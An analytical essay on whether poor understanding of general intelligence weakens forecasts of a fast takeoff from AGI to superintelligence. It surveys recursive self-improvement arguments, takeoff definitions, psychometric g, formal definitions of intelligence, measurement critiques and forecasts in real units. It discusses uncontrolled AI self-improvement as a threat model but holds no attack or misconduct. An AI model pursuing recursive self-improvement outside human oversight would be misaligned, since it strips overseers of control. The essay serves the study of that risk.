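# Does Poor Understanding of General Intelligence Undermine Forecasts of Fast Progress to Superintelligence?

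## What the forecasts say and what the doubt is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human mental work about as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Researchers call the transition from AGI to superintelligence "takeoff", and many expect it to take months or a few years. Sceptics answer that nobody has a good account of general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, so these forecasts have no firm basis. Defenders reply that not knowing what a system will be able to do does not limit how fast it could work or improve. Both positions have roots in a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good.

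### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He was wrong about the date, but that is little evidence about what would happen once such a machine existed.

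The process Good described is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last. Suppose the first round takes twelve months and every round brings the same gain. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them fit within two years. If every round takes twelve months, the machine still improves itself, but at a steady pace. If the easy improvements run out and each round takes twice as long as the one before, progress slows down even though the machine does all the work. Good's premises support the claim that the machine could design a better one, but they do not show which of these series would follow, because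 he gave no account of how quickly improvements get harder to find.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that missing quantity a name in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and researchers. Later the system would pass what he called the crossover, after which its improvement would come mainly from its own work. He also thought recalcitrance would probably hold steady or fall. Because the rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, intelligence would then rise quickly. Bostrom thought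 the takeoff would probably take years or less, though he didn't rule out a slower one.

The guide's author did not think the argument held. One reason, given in a comment below the guide, is that many projects attract more effort over time without coming to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need. The comment adds that Bostrom gave no figures for how much the effort would grow or where the crossover lies. This complaint seems fair, because the equation is true by definition and the forecast depends entirely on guesses about its two terms.

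### Three claims in one forecast

Present-day forecasts usually bundle several predictions together. The philosopher Dan Williams, Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three of them:

1. Within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will greatly speed up AI progress.
2. This will quickly produce superintelligence.
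3. Superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to do so.

Each of these views has proponents. On the first, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away, while allowing that the estimates could be wrong or that obstacles could appear. On the third, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

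One claim can be true while another is false. AI might do nearly all the research at a laboratory and still improve slowly, because experiments have to wait for computer time. A superintelligence might exist for years while factories, clinical trials and courts continue at roughly their old pace. Someone who gives the first claim a 70 percent chance, the second 70 percent if the first is true, and the third 70 percent if both are true, should give all three together about 34 percent. Each claim also combines a direction of change with a speed, and Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale.

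By late 2026 a weak version of the first claim was no longer in much doubt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September that Claude leads 26 percent of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that the companies disagree about what recursive self-improvement is. Some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only AI that improves them with full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, takes the broad view and says it has been going on for years, because people already use one generation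 of models to write code for the next. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that an outside assessment in November estimated Anthropic's recent pace of improvement at roughly twice its earlier pace. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. None of this amounts to an explosion in the sense defined above, and sceptics and believers can both accept it while disagreeing about what comes next.

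### When a takeoff counts as fast

Bostrom classified takeoffs by calendar time. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Many of the forecasts now in dispute are for takeoffs lasting months or a few years, which are moderate by his standard, though both sides commonly call them fast.

Timing a takeoff in this way requires knowing when it starts and ends, which may not be obvious. An AI system can be above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so two observers could date the start years apart. As Williams recounts, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, after more than a century of failed attempts by others, yet AI systems that month still needed people to supervise their research.

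Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to judge takeoff speed by economic growth instead. On his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.) Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, closer to the world economy's current rate, doubling takes about 23 years. So even a "slow" takeoff includes four years of growth several times faster than today's. AI Impacts, a research group, presents this test beside Bostrom's classes in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*. The group looked for past cases in which output doubled much faster than ever before without first passing through an intermediate pace, and found two apparent ones, both before 3000 BC.

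In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson measured the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100 percent. According to the essay *davidson on takeoff speeds*, he estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. Much of this interval falls before AGI, so it includes time that Bostrom's classes leave out.

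The same events can count as a fast takeoff under one definition and a slow takeoff under another. For example, AI somewhat weaker than AGI might spread through the economy and raise growth to 19 percent a year, doubling world output in four years. A laboratory might then build an AGI that improves itself into a superintelligence in three days, and output might double again over the following year. Bostrom's classes would make this a fast takeoff, because AGI became superintelligence in three days. Christiano's test would make it a slow one, because output doubled over four years before it first doubled in a single year.

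In the reverse case, AGI arrives, but regulation and cost keep it out of most work for twenty years, and output grows at 3 percent a year. When superintelligence appears, the economy is about 80 percent larger than when AGI arrived, so it has not yet doubled. It doubles in the next year. Bostrom would call this takeoff slow, but it is fast by Christiano's test. The two differ because Bostrom's classes depend on when superintelligence arrives, which is Williams's second claim, while Christiano's test measures AI's effect on the world, which is closer to the third.

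*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that a steady technical trend can also look sudden in economic figures. If AI accounted for 1 percent of world output and its contribution grew tenfold every year while everything else stood still, total output would grow by 9 percent in the first year and nearly double in the second. AI would grow at the same rate in both years, but in the first it would be too small a share of output to move the total much.

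Many people also use "slow" to mean smooth, without sudden jumps. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well reach superintelligence sooner, because useful AI that comes early can help with the remaining work. Two people who say they expect a slow takeoff may therefore disagree about the date by decades.

### The doubt and the reply

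The sceptics' objection, call it the doubt argument, has two premises:

1. A forecast that AI will pass from human level to far beyond it within months or a few years has a firm basis only if it rests on a good model of general intelligence, one that tells us what general intelligence consists of, what increases it and how hard each further increase is.
2. Nobody has a good model of this kind.
3. Therefore such forecasts have no firm basis.

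One reason for the first premise is that "explosion" describes a rate of growth, and a rate requires a quantity that changes. Another comment below *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of a more powerful computer that may extract twice as many square roots in the same time but forecast the weather only a few days further ahead. It is unclear whether that computer is twice as intelligent or more intelligent by some small fixed amount. The growth of intelligence in the same machines might look explosive on one scale and slow on the other. Bostrom's equation has the same problem, since he found the recalcitrance of AI algorithms hard to judge. Researchers still use rival definitions of intelligence, which supports the second premise.

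Good's paper contains an early version of the doubt. He held that to design an ultraintelligent machine, people would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, and he offered a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memories as a start. Developers instead trained large models on text, improved them by reinforcement learning (training by reward), and got very capable systems without first working out how human thought operates. This weakens the idea that people must understand intelligence to build it, but they may still need to understand it to predict it. Success by trial and training could even make prediction harder, if builders find out what a model can do only after they have made it. Kaplan offers a partial counterexample. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text in its first stage of training, helps researchers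 forecast how strong the model will be after that stage. But forecasting the next model along a familiar trend requires much less than forecasting superintelligence.

A forecast of fast progress may still come true even if it lacks a firm basis. Someone who confidently predicts a slow takeoff is also making a claim about how hard further increases in intelligence will be, so if the first premise holds for fast forecasts, it seems to hold for slow ones too.

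The defenders' answer, the speed reply, runs as follows:

1. How fast an AI system acts or improves depends on its capability and on other things as well, such as how fast its hardware runs, how many copies work at once and how long its experiments take.
2. Not knowing how capable a system will be sets no upper limit on its capability or on any of these other things.
3. Therefore not knowing how capable a system will be does not by itself limit how fast it could act or improve.

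Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. He appealed to this kind of speed when he told the Associated Press, in the report that ABC News carried, that AI research gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. In a cruder version of the argument, Good supposed that computers would send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but he argued that the machine would also have to do a vast number of things in parallel.

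The speed reply, that forecasters' ignorance does not slow down a machine, is hard to fault. It refutes the argument that takeoff will be slow because we do not understand general intelligence. But the doubt argument is that forecasts of fast takeoff lack a basis, which could still be true. Defending such a forecast requires the further claim that faster thinking would bring much faster improvement. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer whose objection *Superintelligence 6* mentions, denied this. He expected progress to hit a bottleneck, a step that does not speed up when thinking does and so limits the overall speed.

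Research on what intelligence is, and on whether one scale can measure it, bears on the premise that nobody has a good model of intelligence. More kinds of evidence could challenge the premise that a forecast needs such a model. Probability theory covers how to forecast under ignorance, evolution and the history of technology offer precedents, and growth models replace intelligence with quantities that are easier to measure, such as research effort and software efficiency. If methods like these predict well, a forecast doesn't need a good model of intelligence, so forecasters' track records matter too.

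The relevant facts for the speed reply are about hardware, the number of copies that can run and the time experiments take. Its second premise needs hardly any evidence, but the added claim that faster thinking brings faster improvement does need it. Controlled tests can measure how well AI does research tasks, and observation of AI companies can show whether the extra work is producing better models sooner.

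## Is general intelligence one thing that can be measured?

The doubt argument assumes that nobody has a good model of general intelligence. Psychologists have worked on one for more than a century, and computer scientists have added others. They disagree about whether general intelligence is a single ability and whether it is a quantity.

### A common factor in test scores

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on the others. He proposed that one general ability, which psychologists call *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarises the evidence since then. Mental tests correlate positively in almost every population studied. A single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores between people.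 When researchers extract this factor from independently built sets of tests, the resulting factors correlate at more than 0.95. *g* also predicts job performance, education and health.

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, argued in 1916 that tests could correlate like this without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws equally on 50 of them picked at random. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, one factor accounts for about 55 percent of the variance, which is within the range found in people.

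Krakauer therefore separates psychometric *g*, a pattern in test scores, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes the pattern. Thomson's followers accept the pattern but deny that such a capacity exists, and the correlations alone can't show whether they are right. This matters for AI because if one capacity lies behind all performance, improving it will improve performance on every task. If Thomson was right, a gain on one task carries over only to tasks that use some of the same small abilities.

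Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI, using 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 in place of people and 14 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) in place of mental tests. Among the 19 models with complete scores on a core set of five benchmarks, one factor explained 90 percent of the variance. In an earlier study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found 66 percent. Progress over time probably explains part of this. Later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on two benchmarks will correlate across the years even if the skills they test have nothing in common.

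Comparing only models from the same period removes some of that effect. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor explained 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent over the next six months, and 64 percent from September 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. This could mean that AI abilities are becoming less correlated as models specialise. But the last period contains only four models, so a few odd scores could have produced the drop.

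A factor of this kind compares the members of a group but doesn't measure how much intelligence any of them has. Krakauer converted it to a scale on which the weakest model with complete data scored 0 and the strongest scored 100. GPT-4 scored 58. Adding a much stronger model to the sample would lower GPT-4's score even though GPT-4 had not changed.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took it to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

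Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
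- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), the weighted total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all get the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In one of their examples, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence because it gets a very high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

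The definition covers minds far above the human level, as a theory of superintelligence must. Its main drawback, as Legg and Hutter acknowledged, is that no program can compute K exactly, so the score can only be approximated. The weights also depend on the reference machine, which is in effect the choice of programming language. Changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, but because K is in the exponent, an extra 20 bits cuts an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Hutter himself, writing with Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

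The formula caps every agent's score at 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and so does the reward in each environment. An agent that scores 0.01 could therefore never have a successor a thousand times as intelligent by this measure. Even in an intelligence explosion, AI's score would eventually have to level off.

### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has another reason for thinking Deep Blue's chess reveals little about intelligence. Developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The comparison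 holds only for a stated range of tasks, and Chollet thinks the choice of range is subjective. He rejected Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and proposed measuring AI against people on the kinds of task people can do.

On this definition, an AI can be highly skilled without being very intelligent. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025, gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game *StarCraft II* after the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself. Even on very generous assumptions about how much professional players practise, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The post puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, partly on the grounds that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. Less than a year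 later, as Mukunda recounts in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A model that learns inefficiently in training can evidently still produce original results, at least in mathematics.

Newer tests are designed to measure Chollet's kind of efficiency directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score for each level compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's total score depended heavily on the software around it. On its highest effort setting, it scored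 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6 percent when the software also preserved its reasoning between steps.

This is a remarkable result on a test designed to expose the gap between AI and people, but it doesn't quite show that GPT-6 Astra learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's original sense. The test counts only actions within a game, not the enormous amount of training that came before it, while Chollet's definition accounts for both built-in knowledge and past experience. The total is also capped at 100 percent, so it can show that AI has caught up with people but almost nothing about how far AI has passed them.

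### A score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) returned to the psychologists' approach. It defined AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of cognitive skills. To make this testable, it used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence built from decades of test data. The theory puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

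The scoring method gives ten broad abilities 10 percent each and divides each share among narrower skills. General knowledge, for example, is made up of common sense, science, social science, history and culture at 2 percent each. An AI that passes everything scores 100 percent, which counts as AGI. The two models that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed scored as follows:

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
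|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total score more than doubled in two years, but that result depends on adding up the scores for each ability. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If we scored each model by its weakest ability, both would get zero, because neither could store new long-term memories, and we would see no progress. If we counted only the abilities with full marks, the count would rise from zero to two. Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are one option among many and recommend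 reporting the score for each ability, since an AI could score 90 percent overall and still have a kind of amnesia.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar assessment. It credits the definition with a precise comparison group and a theory that was not designed to judge AI. But it argues that the choice of tests for AI, their weights and the pass mark were discretionary, and that people who use the score should disclose these choices.

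A bigger limitation for takeoff forecasts is that the scale stops at 100 percent, where AGI begins, so it can't measure progress from AGI to superintelligence. It also gives little weight to thinking speed, the advantage that the speed reply relies on. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than people could gain at most ten points for its speed.

### The dispute over whether people are general

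Hendrycks and colleagues treat humans as the only existing example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, disputed in December 2025 that humans are an example of it. In an exchange reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. As an example, he said people are terrible at chess because they don't have the memory to search through enough moves. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He was more impressed that people had invented chess than bothered that they play it badly. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that with enough time, memory and data the human brain could in theory learn anything computable.

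LeCun and colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), arguing that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem.

Hassabis and LeCun seem to use the word "general" differently. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary laptop running the right program could also learn anything computable, so Hassabis's standard doesn't separate strong systems from weak ones. No finite system could meet LeCun's standard. Neither denies that people can learn medicine, plumbing and advanced mathematics, and the usual definitions of AGI require only that breadth.

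LeCun's position also supports slow forecasts less than it seems to. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at anything important they do and could also do useful things they can't. That is close to superintelligence. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks, and they say AI doesn't need to be general to be extremely useful. A specialised system that was very good at AI research could start recursive self-improvement. LeCun has called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional" because he doesn't expect language models to get there, but someone could agree with him about that and still think people are perfectly general.

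### Does intelligence come in amounts?

Another objection, which the psychologist Joel Michell made against his own field, accepts that intelligence is real but denies that it is a quantity. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) wrote that scientists first have to show that an attribute is quantitative and then find a way to measure it. Length is quantitative because lengths have an order and add up, so a two-metre rod is as long as two one-metre rods laid end to end. Nationality isn't quantitative, even if we give every country a number. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) noted that in 1901, three years before Spearman's paper, the mathematician Otto Hölder had set out what makes something a quantity, and that the usual training in psychological testing still left this work out.

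Intelligence can't be added directly, the way lengths can by laying rods end to end, but researchers can look indirectly for additive structure. One indirect method, conjoint measurement, examines how two factors trade off in producing a result. To apply it to *g*, researchers would need a way to identify a person's general ability and each specific ability without relying on test scores. Michell wrote, in a passage quoted in a book review by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, that this would take a theory of general intelligence developed "well beyond its present state". Some test theorists think he is too strict. They use models in which the chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between a person's ability and the problem's difficulty, and they check these models against data. A good fit is some evidence that ability is quantitative, but they can test that assumption only together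 with the rest of the model.

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, applied Michell's argument to AI forecasts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and extrapolated to AGI by 2027. Brock objects that both claims assume intelligence can be measured on a scale with equal steps, which nobody has established. An IQ score shows where a person stands relative to others, so someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond, the next step up, is about four times as hard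 as corundum.

Suppose a laboratory releases a new AI system every year, and all we can establish is that each is more intelligent than the last. Any set of rising numbers will then do as a scale. Here are three:

| Year | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 75 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 93.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 96.9 |

On scale A, intelligence doubles every year, which looks like an explosion. Scale B is the base-2 logarithm of scale A, and on it intelligence rises in a straight line. On scale C, which is 100 × (1 − 1/A), progress slows as it approaches a ceiling of 100. All three scales put the same systems in the same order, so if intelligence can only be ranked, none of these curves is more correct than the others. Changing the scale can even remove growth that reaches infinity. A score of 1/(10 − t) in year t becomes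 infinite in year ten, but replacing each score x with −1/x gives t − 10, which rises by one each year and passes through zero in year ten.

The order of the systems and their arrival dates are the same on every scale. If the system in year 1 matches people and the system in year 3 is far better than people at nearly every mental task, the takeoff lasted two years whatever scale we use. So the objection does little to weaken a forecast that superintelligence will follow AGI within two years. It weakens the claim that each round of progress will come faster than the last more, because to judge that claim we need to know when two rounds have brought the same gain.

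Kevin Kelly goes further and doubts that minds can be ranked at all. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium, he argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

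This makes many comparisons impossible, but a system that is better than another on every dimension is better however we weigh the dimensions. Superintelligence, as usually defined, comes close to being better than people on every dimension. Kelly's real disagreement with the forecasters is over whether such a system will ever exist. He makes a prediction about engineering, which could turn out to be wrong, that no single AI will outperform people at everything they do, just as no single machine outperforms an average person at every physical task.

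### The chess example

Kelly also complained that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, and that nobody could show him the same growth in its intelligence. In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. Elo ratings measure playing strength from results, and a player rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the time. The programs' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power grew by about 60 percent a year and algorithms improved at a similar rate.

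Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. If the rate at which a machine improves its successors is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, intelligence at time T would grow roughly like T × log T, only slightly faster than a straight line. He didn't claim to know that machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible. He concluded that Good wasn't justified in calling an intelligence explosion unquestionable, and that people who predict one should explain why machine design would be different.

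That conclusion seems right, but the contrast between exponential inputs and linear outputs also depends on the scale used to measure output. A 100-point Elo lead gives a 64 percent chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Felten called Elo the natural measure of skill, but someone who preferred odds could plot the same 30 years of chess as exponential growth in both input and output.

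Two facts about chess hold whatever scale is used to measure skill. Programmers had to keep multiplying computing power and improving algorithms to get each further gain of 100 points. The programs also did not design the chips they ran on, so their gains in skill never improved those inputs. The chess record is evidence of how much extra computing power improves skill, but it doesn't show what happens when the skill is chip design or AI research, where returns may diminish more slowly or more quickly.

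### Forecasts in real units

Forecasters can avoid most of these difficulties by dropping the word "intelligence". They can predict how many hours of skilled human work an AI will be able to do in one task (its time horizon), how much an hour of that work will cost, or how many years' worth of research will be done in a year. Mukunda criticizes forecasts of AI's power, but several that he discusses already take this form. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought use a model to estimate a roughly 60 percent chance that fully automated AI research would fit three years of progress into one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

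Nobody needs a theory of *g* to understand these predictions or to check them later. Ten hours is twice as long as five in any unit of time. One of the main reasons for the doubt argument's first premise is that a forecast of explosive growth needs a quantity that grows. These predictions have one, so that reason doesn't count against them. They still need evidence, though. Someone who predicts three years of progress in one year needs evidence that AI will speed up research by that much.

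A unit such as a "year of progress" is clear only if it refers to something fixed. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, three years of progress means a 27-fold cut, which researchers can measure. A century of progress in biology has no such definition, so people could disagree about whether it had happened. Money is easy to count but can be a poor measure of intelligence. Brock points out that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, although a firm could earn that much from a product nobody would call a mind. He adds that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her pay.

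The most serious problem is that gains on the tasks researchers measure may not carry over to the ones they don't. The dispute between Spearman and Thomson matters here because their theories predict different results. In the example with 100 small abilities, suppose developers improve all 50 that one test uses. Scores on a second test picked at random will rise about half as much, and scores on a third that uses none of the 50 won't rise at all. If training had instead raised a single general capacity behind all the tests, scores would rise on every test. The high correlations between benchmarks fit either explanation, especially when companies train their models to do well on all the popular benchmarks.

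Some direct evidence suggests that benchmark performance carries over only weakly to real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that rank highest on its own index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. This is one employer with a demanding standard, but the tasks were research work, which is close to what forecasts of recursive self-improvement are about. The ARC-AGI-3 result points the other way, because GPT-6 Astra played well in games that it had to work out for itself.

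Mukunda argues that carry-over should be uneven because intelligence is powerful where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding and mathematics, and much less powerful where feedback is slow. OpenAI's models needed only 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes problem, but a cure for cancer requires experiments on living systems that can take years. He cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for about 4 percent of the cost, while 80 percent went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

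By this reasoning, AI research is a relatively favourable case, because much of it is writing code and running tests on computers. Progress there could be fast even if it carried over poorly to medicine or manufacturing. A forecast that AI will automate AI research therefore depends only on progress carrying over to a fairly narrow group of tasks, many of them similar to those benchmarks already cover. A forecast of superintelligence depends on it carrying over to nearly every mental task, including those with slow feedback and no good test.

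## What ignorance does to a forecast

A forecast stated in hours or years avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. A sceptic can still object that someone without a theory of intelligence has no firm basis for the numbers. How strong this objection is depends on what "no firm basis" means. It could mean that fast takeoff is unproven. It could mean that fast takeoff is improbable, with a chance of perhaps 2 percent. Or it could mean that people should assume slow change when they plan, invest or make laws, until someone shows otherwise.

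If nobody understands general intelligence, it is easy to accept that fast takeoff is unproven. But an outcome can be unproven without being improbable. Nobody can prove that a tossed coin will land heads, yet the chance is 50 percent. Even an improbable outcome can be worth preparing for. A fire in a particular house this year is improbable, but a careful owner still buys insurance. Concluding that fast takeoff is improbable, or that we should assume slow change, therefore takes further premises.

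### What sceptics ask for

In a video from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi called it baseless to claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030. She said the claim relies on recursive self-improvement, and that nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to carry out to build something smarter than people. Anyone who could, she argued, would have built it already. She concluded that there is no rational basis for concern.

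Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that this reasoning would apply to any technology that doesn't exist yet, and so to economists' forecasts of growth, which depend mainly on new technology. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Häggström says that by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was justified and the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons had no rational basis.

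This is a good reply to the demand for a blueprint, but it doesn't show that forecasters can do without any understanding. By 1939 physicists had split uranium in the laboratory and knew roughly how a bomb would work. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, gives an example of what a good theory adds. Before the first bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They found a satisfactory margin of safety and trusted the result because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws of intelligence, so nobody can be as sure about takeoff as those physicists were about the atmosphere. But if they had understood nuclear reactions poorly, it would have been reckless to conclude that the atmosphere wouldn't burn.

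Alexander Kruel, a blogger, made a more detailed demand in 2012 when he criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a charity concerned with the dangers of AI. He argued that any abstract analysis of fast takeoff would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI, and that the best theories of intelligence were too far removed from real machines to help. He added that the forecast depends on many things being true at once: fast recursive self-improvement has to be logically possible, physically possible, economically feasible and the default result of building AGI, and people have to develop AGI quickly.

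Kruel gave no figures, and his five premises overlap, so multiplying a separate probability for each would count the same doubt several times. Giving each an 80 percent chance, for example, would produce 33 percent. But whatever happens by default must be feasible, and whatever is feasible must be possible. So if there is an 80 percent chance that fast self-improvement is the default result, the chance that all three of these premises hold is also 80 percent. The premise about developing AGI quickly isn't needed, since a fast takeoff could follow an AGI that took decades to build.

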